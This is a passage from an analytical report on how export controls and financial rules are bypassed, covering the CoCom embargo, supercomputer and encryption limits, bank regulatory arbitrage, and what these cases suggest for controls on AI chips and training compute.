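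East Germany ran its own procurement business, Kommerzielle Koordinierung (Commercial Coordination), or KoKo. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, an officer of the Stasi secret police, headed it. From 1966 KoKo earned Western currency by almost any means, including arms deals, sales of art and payments from West Germany for the release of political prisoners. By 1989 it operated about 180 front companies in the West and had earned nearly 25 billion West German marks, some of which it spent on embargoed technology.

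A front company exploits the lighter controls that usually apply to sales between friendly countries. The seller deals with what looks like an ordinary Western customer, who then sells the goods east. The National Academies panel considered supervision of exports to countries outside CoCom the weakest part of the system. CoCom members asked only a handful of those countries for proof of where goods had ended up, and few members checked Western buyers in person.

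KoKo's purchases also helped East Germany try to make its own advanced memory chips, which was even harder than cloning computers. In September 1988 the Carl Zeiss works in Jena presented the East German leader, Erich Honecker, with samples of a one-megabit chip. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never did. It spent roughly 14 billion East German marks on microelectronics in the second half of the 1980s. By a commonly quoted estimate, even the older 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks to make, when foreign suppliers sold a comparable one for the equivalent of 17 to 20 marks.

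In October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the head of East Germany's planning commission, told the leadership that subsidies for using and exporting the country's chips exceeded 3 billion marks a year. The embargo was only partly responsible for these costs. It made equipment expensive and cut factories off from spare parts and advice from its makers. But even without the embargo, a country of about 16 million people would have struggled to match the memory chip prices of Japanese manufacturers, which could spread the cost of a factory over a world market.

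### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The suppliers in the best-known breach of CoCom's rules knew they were breaking them. Between December 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight large milling machines. Four could move the cutting tool along nine axes at once and four along five. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers. The machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut ship propellers very precisely. Accurately shaped propellers make less noise, and submarines are detected mainly by their noise.

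CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the trading company that handled the paperwork told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler machine, and they believed it. The deception came out only because one of the trading company's employees, Hitori Kumagai, informed on it. The Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine in April 1987, more than four years after deliveries began.

In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. The chairman and president of Toshiba, the parent company, had already resigned. The American penalties were potentially far more expensive. For three years, Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and excluded both parent companies from US government contracts. After its subsidiary was caught evading the embargo, Toshiba turned to confrontation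 and lobbied heavily to soften the sanctions.

How much the machines quieted Soviet submarines is still disputed. The Pentagon concluded that they had contributed to a rapid recent improvement. Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, argued that American submarines could now detect Soviet ones at only half the previous range, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion.

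It is hard to give Toshiba so much of the blame, because quieter Soviet submarines had started to enter service in the late 1970s, before its machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had also told the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. Norwegian police found that a French company, Forest, had supplied the same shipyard with three four- or five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers in 1975 and 1976. Toshiba's nine-axis machines were better, so the sale probably helped, but the measurements that would show how much are secret.

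CoCom's members responded by tightening enforcement and shortening the list of controlled products (*West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a news report of January 1988). The shorter list gave officials fewer goods to watch.

### What the embargo achieved and what it cost

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet Union was 10 to 12 years behind the West in microelectronics in the mid-1970s and four to six years behind by 1985. It attributed most of this gain to Western equipment obtained through diversion. If that is right, the lag roughly halved in a decade mainly because the embargo was bypassed. The remaining lag was still large, because the number of components on a leading chip doubled about every two years. Being four to six years behind meant having chips with between a quarter and an eighth as many components.

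The embargo therefore failed to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc, but it may have caused some delay. Its military effect varied, because not every weapon needs the newest chips. The same Pentagon report rated Soviet technology for tanks, artillery and surface-to-air missiles as roughly level with the West's or slightly ahead.

Few people tried to estimate the embargo's benefits in dollars. In 1985 a study for the Pentagon looked at 79 militarily important cases, mostly licence applications that the government had rejected, and estimated that approval would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The National Academies panel gave the estimate little weight, because the study assumed that refusing a licence kept the Soviet Union from getting the technology. The panel asked for the supporting data and did not get it.

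The panel relied on the consultant William Finan for its cost estimates. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the direct cost to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion, with 188,000 jobs lost. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to communist countries for $1.4 billion. Western customers could avoid American licensing delays by buying elsewhere, so much of the burden fell on trade that the controls were never meant to stop.

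Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Pentagon, denounced the report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Finan considered his estimate conservative because it left out long-term damage to customer relations. But lost sales overstate the loss to the economy, since workers and factories can make other things. Adding lost profits to lost sales also seems to count some money twice.

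The breadth of the controls also made them harder to enforce. Up to half of the non-military manufactured goods the United States exported in 1985 needed some form of licence, and 90 per cent of licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries. A US customs officer abroad told the National Academies panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

### Was the lag due to the embargo?

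Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a leading history of CoCom, describes the embargo as useful but heavily dependent on American leadership. In his account, CoCom worked best when Washington limited it to goods of clear military value and applied the rules consistently at home. It weakened in the 1970s, when the United States did neither very well. If Mastanduno is right, the leaks came partly from poor management, and a better-run embargo would have delayed Soviet weapons for longer.

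Others, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, put most of the blame on Soviet planning. The Office had every reason to emphasise the power of export controls, but it attributed the Soviet need for Western technology mainly to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet basic science was strong, but industry was bad at putting new devices into mass production. A factory manager with an annual output target to meet had little reason to stop the line and install a new process. The Soviet Union also lagged in goods that CoCom mostly did not restrict, such as cars.

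Planning seems to be the larger cause of the general lag, but the embargo may still have had a large effect in microelectronics. Chipmaking depends on specialised tools, and Soviet leaders would hardly have paid double for Western equipment if their own factories could have produced it. The two causes also reinforced each other, because an economy that is bad at developing substitutes suffers more when suppliers cut it off. The lag therefore can't be divided into fixed shares between them.

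To measure the embargo's effect, we would need to compare the Soviet Union with a similar country that could buy Western technology freely, and there was none. Japan and South Korea caught up in memory chips with good access to Western technology, but their companies also competed in world markets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of access from that of competition. Comparing the looser 1970s with the stricter 1980s is not much more reliable. The collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests in 1976–80 and were on course to meet over 5,000 in the next five years, despite the tighter rules. But the Soviet government was also making more requests, and the collectors might have met even more of them without those rules.

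The CoCom record is more useful for understanding how states bypass controls than for judging how much difference controls make. It supports the prediction that controls leak heavily where there are many sellers. It fits less well with the idea that evasion comes first and substitution grows later, since Soviet engineers were cloning IBM computers years before most of the diversions the Pentagon documented.

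Some of the ways around the embargo would be harder to use for AI chips. Soviet engineers could copy a chip with a few thousand transistors by studying its layers under a microscope. A modern AI processor has tens of billions, and even a perfect copy of the design would be of little use without a factory able to print it. In 1985 the Pentagon already expected growing complexity to make copying much slower. Smuggling would also involve more shipments for investigators to find, because a milling machine can cut propellers for decades, while a frontier AI developer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them every few years. The most advanced chips also come from far fewer factories than most goods on CoCom's lists did.

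Other differences favour those trying to bypass the controls. A Chinese developer can rent computing power abroad without moving any hardware, whereas a Soviet shipyard needed its milling machines on site. China also has competing private companies, a huge manufacturing sector and close commercial ties with the countries that control the technology. If central planning was the main reason the Soviet Union stayed behind, a similar embargo on China would probably produce a smaller or shorter lag.

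## Limits on supercomputers and encryption that technology overtook

The Cold War embargo was much more effective at blocking the most powerful computers than machine tools or chipmaking equipment. In *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, were few in number and depended on the maker's engineers. During the 1990s, computers of the same power became ordinary office equipment, and the controls lost most of their effect. Controls on encryption software failed in a similar way, but their opponents also fought them in court and in Congress.

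### A limit that rose a thousandfold

The United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and from 1984 they coordinated their export rules. At first they listed the ten or so fastest machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a numerical limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials worked out a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the number of processors, how fast they carried out instructions and the length of the numbers they handled. The calculation was quick because it didn't require running any software. One MTOPS is very roughly a million floating-point operations per second, so a single Nvidia H100 would have a rating of several hundred million MTOPS.

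The first two limits in the table are the levels at which a computer legally counted as a supercomputer. The others are the levels above which a sale to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
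| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Some of these changes took effect months after the government announced them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, calculated that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years (GAO's *Export Controls* (2002)), equivalent to doubling about every ten months. Even so, ordinary computers kept catching up. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough to have counted as supercomputers ten years earlier.

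### Networks of ordinary processors

The limit applied to single machines, but buyers could often make a machine more powerful after the sale. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million, and customers could add the extra processors themselves. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a manufacturer might know where every machine was without knowing how powerful its owner had made it.

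Buyers could also link many computers into a cluster, each working on part of a problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an earlier audit, reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the export limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said the skills to do this were also available in China and India. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

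India had already begun replacing imported computers with its own. In 1986 its weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer, but the security conditions kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building parallel computers from commercially available processors, so they did not need a domestic chip industry. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second.

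However, a cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer. Its parts exchanged data over ordinary networks, which Goodman and colleagues judged 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside purpose-built machines. This mattered a great deal for weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation needs frequent results from its neighbours, but little for problems that split into independent pieces, as many image-processing tasks do. Clusters were also harder to operate than to build. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match single high-performance machines, although the State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible.

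Some buyers broke the rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe reports that Russia evaded American licensing to obtain 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States that November. These cases suggest that some buyers would still go to some trouble to get the better machines.

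Industry lobbying also helped to raise the limit. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. The government told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together came to about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the companies in 2002, only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. The licensing burden was also small. In 2001, exporters filed only 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one. The limit would probably have had to rise eventually as technology improved, but lobbying seems to have brought the increase forward.

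### When a limit is useful

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for choosing the limit. It starts from three conditions:

- Some important military uses need powerful computers.
- Hostile countries have the skill to pursue those uses.
- Governments can control the computers in question.

If either of the first two conditions fails, there is no reason for a control. If the third fails, the control cannot work.

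A limit is useful only if it is no lower than the level that governments cannot control. That level is the speed of the most powerful computer that a hostile country can make for itself or of the most powerful Western computer that exporters and officials cannot keep track of, whichever is faster. Goodman and colleagues considered a computer hard to track if it was small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold through dealers in large numbers. They assumed that a new model became hard to track after about two years, because by then many customers had one and a second-hand market was developing.

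The ceiling comes from the uses that the government wants to prevent. The researchers reviewed records of about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked how powerful a computer each application needed at minimum, because people often used computers much faster than necessary. A useful limit must be above the floor and below the needs of at least some important uses, preferably just below those of a large group of them.

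In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the floor at about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of underwater listening equipment, began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so a limit anywhere from 4,200 to just under 7,000 would have protected both. They expected the floor to reach 4,800 in 1996, which still left room below 7,000. In 1997 they expected it to reach about 7,600, within the range of the first group, and a limit could then reliably protect only the uses from 10,000 up. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which a limit could no longer protect most of the second group either.

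The government's choices look weak by this test. The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers, which took effect in January 1996, was near the top of the useful range. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least once a year, but the government did not announce an increase until July 1999, about two years after the floor was due to pass the limit. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the floor from the start. It could make exporters look more closely at a customer, but it could not keep that much computing power from a determined army.

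Their numbers were rough. They had about three months for the whole study, and they asked people for the least computing power they could work with, so the answers were partly subjective. American practice might also overstate how much power is needed, since scientists with poor computers sometimes find methods that need less. They hardly considered clusters when calculating the floor, so the true floor was probably higher for problems that were easy to divide among machines.

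Some limits can still hold under this test. Some uses were far above the floor, such as processing signals from a new type of towed sonar array, which would need at least 120,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues expected faster computers to create more uses of this kind. In a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify uses that met all three conditions. A limit therefore fails for one use after another, and the government has to decide whether the remaining uses justify keeping it.

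### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each additional bit doubles that number. A 56-bit key therefore takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key, and nobody can search all the values of a 128-bit key.

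The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that until 1996 American law treated encryption products with keys of more than 40 bits as munitions, which companies could not export without the State Department's permission. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, showed how little protection the permitted products gave by finding a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked workstations. Networks of ordinary computers thus weakened both controls, by getting round the limit on supercomputers and by making the permitted encryption useless to customers.

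In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to develop key recovery, a way of retrieving the key without the user's help. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

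Foreign customers could choose strong foreign encryption over weak American products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues judged the foreign products to be, on average, comparable in quality to American ones. The count does not measure use, and most people outside the United States probably used whatever encryption came with their American web browser. But anyone with a serious reason to hide messages from American intelligence could easily find a suitable product.

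American companies also moved development abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary with programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library in Australia. Because they wrote the software there, American export law did not cover it in the same way. This jurisdiction shopping cost little because the company needed only programmers and computers.

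Printing source code in books was another way around the rules. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an American engineer, export a book containing encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program) but not a floppy disk with the same code. The Commerce Department's later rules also exempted printed code. In 1997 the company behind Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a popular email encryption program, published the program's source code in a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and turned them back into a working program. This was an unusually pure case of avoidance, because they obtained the controlled software without breaking the export rules.

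### The challenge in court and Congress

Daniel Bernstein fought the encryption rules openly. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A federal district judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld the decision two to one. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to hear the case again.

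Software companies lobbied Congress for relief because they were losing foreign customers. A sponsor of one bill told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would let companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in 1999, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

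In September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax the rules, and it published the changes on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a government review of the product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls as product review, reports after export, and licensing for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Bernstein's case never produced a final ruling on the old rules because the government changed them first.

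It is hard to say which form of pressure mattered most. The administration announced its retreat four months after the panel's ruling, but it also faced the lobbying and several hundred foreign products. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a page about the Hoffman project, says the count arguably led to changes in the rules. The university has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Hoffman team did present the findings to Congress. Bypass gave the campaigners some of their best evidence for arguing that the rules hurt American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it.

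The split between those who bypassed the rules and those who fought them also fits the theory that people fight a rule when it is hard for them to bypass. A determined user could download a foreign program in minutes, but a large American software company could not easily move all its engineers abroad, and an academic who wanted to publish at home gained nothing from foreign products.

The supercomputer test explains why the encryption limit was so weak. Any personal computer could run strong encryption, and anyone could copy the program at almost no cost, so the floor was strong encryption itself. The ceiling was the shortest key that would defeat American intelligence, which was certainly shorter than 128 bits. Once strong programs were circulating abroad, no key length was both possible and useful to control.

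The limit did slow the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products, and its effects continued after it ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption once meant for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### Applying the test to AI

A limit on training compute can be tested the same way. The floor is the largest training run that a developer could complete on smuggled, rented, home-made or previously purchased chips. The ceiling is the compute needed for the capability the government wants to control. If the most a developer could secretly run were 1,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the floor would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁵ would be above it. With 10,000 chips, the floor would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵, and the same limit would be too low to enforce. A limit of 10²⁶ would be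 enforceable, but it would help only if the capability took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and better training methods lower the compute needed each year.

Published models can also raise the floor, and the withdrawn US diffusion rule took account of this. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule's control on model weights in effect exempted any closed model that was no better than the best open ones. This made foreign availability part of the rule, much as the encryption bill would have done.

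A limit on total training compute avoids one fault of the MTOPS limit, because it counts the work of all the chips together. Limits on the performance of individual chips still have this fault. Gupta et al. (2024) call them a "whack-a-mole approach" and note that the Chinese company Tencent trained a large language model on Nvidia's H20 chips, which complied with the American rules at the time. Ordinary processors could also catch up with a fixed chip limit again. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the American rules as written would apply to general-purpose processors once they became fast enough.

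The two periods differ mainly in how much computing the leading users want. The military uses of the 1990s mostly had fixed needs. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a common account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray, and any later computer of that power could have done the same work. New uses appeared, but many military users chose cheaper machines near the floor. AI developers, by contrast, have made their largest training runs several times larger each year for more than a decade, because they expect more compute to produce better models. While this continues, the largest runs can stay well beyond the capacity of a hidden cluster, so a limit may help a government that wants to preserve its lead. It is much less useful for permanently denying a particular capability, because the compute needed for that capability does not grow with the largest runs.

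## What studies of banks measure about regulatory arbitrage

Finance offers better evidence of leakage than the Cold War embargo does. Nobody can say how far the Soviet Union would have got without the embargo, because there was no similar country to compare it with. But bank regulators have often tightened a rule for some lenders and not for others in the same market, and economists have used the difference to estimate leakage.

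### Dollars in London

The biggest move of money away from a rule happened before economists had such methods. From the 1930s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. It also made banks keep part of their deposits in reserves that earned nothing. Neither rule covered dollars deposited in London. In June 1955 Midland Bank, a British bank, offered 1⅞ per cent on 30-day dollar deposits, when American banks could pay at most 1 per cent. By rough estimates that leave out most lending between banks, the market for dollar deposits outside the United States, called Eurodollars, grew from about $9 billion in 1964 to $46 billion in 1970 and more than $400 billion in 1980.

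The reserve rule alone gave London an advantage. If an American bank lends at 8 per cent but has to leave a tenth of each deposit idle, it earns 7.2 per cent on the deposit. A London bank with no such rule can pay the depositor 0.8 percentage points more and make the same profit.

The Federal Reserve was slow to respond, as Kane's regulatory dialectic would predict. It imposed a reserve requirement on American banks' Eurodollar borrowing in 1969, fourteen years after Midland's offer. In 1981 it let banks take foreign deposits at home on much the same terms as in London. But arbitrage was not the only cause of the Eurodollar market's growth, and the growth figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The market kept expanding after the Federal Reserve lifted the interest limits on large deposits between 1970 and 1973, partly because oil exporters had many more dollars to deposit. Soviet-bloc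 banks also preferred to keep their dollars in Europe, where the American government could not easily freeze them.

### Foreign branches in Britain

A bank funds its loans with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and with capital, mainly shareholders' money. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more, so that the bank can absorb losses. Capital costs banks more than deposits do, so a higher minimum tends to reduce lending. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, measured how much of that reduction other lenders made up.

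Between 1998 and 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent. The sample included 104 of these banks, some British-owned and some British subsidiaries of foreign banks, and 173 branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of the bank abroad, so its home regulator set its minimum, typically at a flat 8 per cent.

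To show cause and effect, the researchers needed changes in the minimum that were not a response to lending. The authority seems to have based its decisions mainly on how a bank was organised and how it reported, and changes in a bank's bad loans did not predict those decisions. When the authority raised a bank's minimum by one percentage point, growth in that bank's business lending fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

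Aiyar and colleagues then matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher minimums reduced those banks' lending growth by 1 per cent, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 per cent. But the average branch had only £630 million of loans, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. There were more branches than regulated banks, and in total they lent about 11 per cent as much. Three times 11 per cent gives a leakage of about a third.

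This calculation is rough, because it multiplies averages. Across the six estimates for the branches, leakage ranges from about 30 to 36 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the study did not count borrowers who issued bonds or borrowed from banks abroad instead. Still, most of the effect seems to have survived, even though unregulated lenders operated in the same market. Switching lenders quickly is hard because a business loan requires a detailed contract and some knowledge of the borrower. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that loans moved more readily between a British subsidiary and a branch owned by the same banking group than between unrelated banks.

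### The same risk with a tenth of the capital

Before the 2007 financial crisis, many large banks avoided capital requirements while keeping the business themselves. They set up companies called conduits, which bought loans and securities with money raised by selling short-term debt called commercial paper. The assets typically lasted three to five years, while the paper came due in 30 days or less, so a conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors thought the paper was safe because the bank guaranteed it.

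The capital a bank needed depended on the wording of its guarantee. If the guarantee covered bad loans, regulators treated the loans as the bank's own. A "liquidity guarantee" needed far less capital because, in principle, it covered only the risk that the conduit could not sell new commercial paper, and it lapsed if the loans defaulted. But banks defined default so that the paper would almost always fall due before the guarantee lapsed, which meant that in practice they covered the bad loans as well.

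With a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, a bank needs $80 million of capital to hold $1 billion of ordinary company loans itself. If a conduit holds them under a liquidity guarantee, the American rules of 2004 count only a tenth of the amount, so the bank needs $8 million. If the loans lose 5 per cent of their value, the bank loses $50 million either way, but in the second case its required capital covers less than a sixth of the loss.

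*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) uses credit-rating reports on almost every conduit from 2001 to 2009. The amount of conduit paper doubled to $1.3 trillion between January 2004 and July 2007. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. When that ratio was one standard deviation higher, conduit activity was lower by about 40 per cent of the average. The researchers found no such relationship for full credit guarantees, which protected investors in nearly the same way but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. This is good evidence that the capital rules were an important motive, since a bank that simply wanted the assets could have used either guarantee.

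When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, the banks bore most of the losses. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding that July had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. The arbitrage had moved the assets off the banks' books, but the banks still carried the risk that the capital rules were meant to guard against.

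### Mortgages and company loans outside the banks

Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of banking regulation. Their share of new American home loans rose from about 30 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2015. Regulation of ordinary banks became stricter over those years, but online lending also improved, so the growth might have had little to do with arbitrage.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, compared American counties by how much new regulation affected local banks. They looked at capital requirements, the treatment of rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of a regulator with a reputation for being lax. Banks cut back more where these burdens were greater, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

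To estimate how much each cause contributed to the national growth, the researchers built a model in which banks, online lenders and other shadow banks compete for borrowers. The lenders differ in regulatory burden, costs and convenience. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30 per cent. On that estimate, regulation would account for about 12 points of the 20-point rise in market share.

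The 60 per cent is the share of the shadow banks' growth that came from regulation, whereas the leakage rate that Aiyar and colleagues estimated for Britain is the share of the regulated banks' reduction that other lenders replaced. The 60 per cent also depends more on assumptions, because the researchers had to infer the causes of the growth from interest rates and market shares. On this estimate, anyone who counted all of the shadow banks' growth as an effect of regulation would overstate that effect by two-thirds.

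Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks in loans that were easy to sell on, but could do little where the lender had to keep the loan and fund it. Most of the shadow banks' mortgages were easy to sell because government-backed institutions such as Fannie Mae guaranteed them, so the bypass relied on another part of the government's housing policy.

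In company lending, some of the risk may have come back to the banks. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from making risky loans to heavily indebted companies, and they clarified it the following year. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarification. Some of the lending then moved to non-banks. These did not seem to lend more carelessly than banks, but they increased their borrowing from banks, possibly to fund the new loans. If so, the banks still had some exposure to the same companies, although the non-banks' investors would usually take losses first.

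### Deposits that moved to another tax haven

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens had signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, and those treaties did nothing to help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

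*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) uses restricted data on deposits in 13 tax havens, broken down by the depositors' country, for each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. With this data, Johannesen and Zucman could compare the change in French deposits in Switzerland after a French–Swiss treaty, for example, with the change for pairs of countries that had no treaty.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. Some of the money belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties, and Johannesen and Zucman think it likely that tax evaders owned about half. If so, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 per cent. Most of the fall in deposits came at least two quarters after the signing.

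Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in havens that still had no treaty with it, and total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19. In one case that became public, a wealth manager was caught on tape suggesting that a French client move $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

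Most evaders may have left their deposits where they were because the treaties posed little threat. A government could request information only about a particular person, and only with good grounds for suspicion. The United States made just 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The data may also understate the response, because shell companies in other havens held almost a quarter of the deposits on paper, and the data do not show who owned those companies. The episode supports the prediction that people will move to the nearest place a rule leaves out, but not that most will do so quickly.

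### Remedies that follow the owner, the risk or the customer

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. It did business in about 70 countries, and no regulator supervised the whole group. This made it easier for executives to hide large losses and fraud until regulators shut the bank down in July 1991. Regulators have had some success when they have stopped letting a company's legal address determine which rules apply.

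The following year the Basel Committee, through which the main banking regulators agree common standards, called for consolidated supervision of every international bank. One capable home regulator would oversee the whole group, and other countries could restrict or refuse a bank without such a regulator. This made BCCI's structure much harder to repeat, although it is hard to say how much arbitrage it prevented. Consolidated supervision did not prevent conduits, because it depends on the rules defining the group properly, and the capital rules let banks leave out most conduit assets when calculating how much capital they needed.

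Spain and Portugal required banks to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for the same assets on their own books, and Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if banks used conduits mainly to hold less capital.

Whether a rule applies can also depend on the customer. Under Basel III, an international agreement on bank regulation, a country can require banks to hold extra capital against loans to its borrowers during a boom, and other members' regulators apply the same requirement, up to an agreed level, to their own banks' loans there. A French bank's London branch would then face the British requirement on its British loans. This closes much of the gap that Aiyar and colleagues measured, but a borrower can still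 turn to a non-bank lender. The American chip rules similarly require a licence for any buyer headquartered in China, wherever its office is.

For tax havens, Johannesen and Zucman recommended a single agreement covering all of them at once, so that the money would have nowhere left to go. Governments later came much closer to this. Since 2017, more than 100 jurisdictions have joined a system in which banks report foreigners' accounts automatically rather than on request. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, has estimated that offshore tax evasion fell by about two-thirds in under ten years. The United States has not joined the system, which leaves a large gap.

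The American government has a further advantage because large dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through accounts at banks in the United States, a process called dollar clearing. Eurodollar deposits escaped American interest limits, but the banks that held them still needed American banks to settle payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaching sanctions by moving money through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion, and New York's regulator suspended some of its dollar clearing for a year.

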